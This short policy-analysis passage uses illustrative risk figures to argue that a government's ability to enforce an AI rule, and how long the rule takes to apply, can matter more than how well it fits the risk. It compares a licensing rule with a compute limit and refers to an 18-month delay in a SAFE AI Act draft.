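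A government's ability to enforce a tool can matter more than how well the tool fits the risk. Suppose a licensing rule would remove 40 units of risk if fully enforced, but officials have only enough staff to achieve a quarter of that, or 10 units. A cruder limit on computing power would remove 20 units if fully enforced, and officials can achieve 90 percent of that, or 18 units.

Delay reduces the benefit further. If the risk is spread evenly over five years, an 18-month wait like the one in the SAFE AI Act draft lowers the licensing rule's total benefit from 10 units to 7. If most of the risk comes in those first 18 months, the rule will do little good, even if it fits the risk well.
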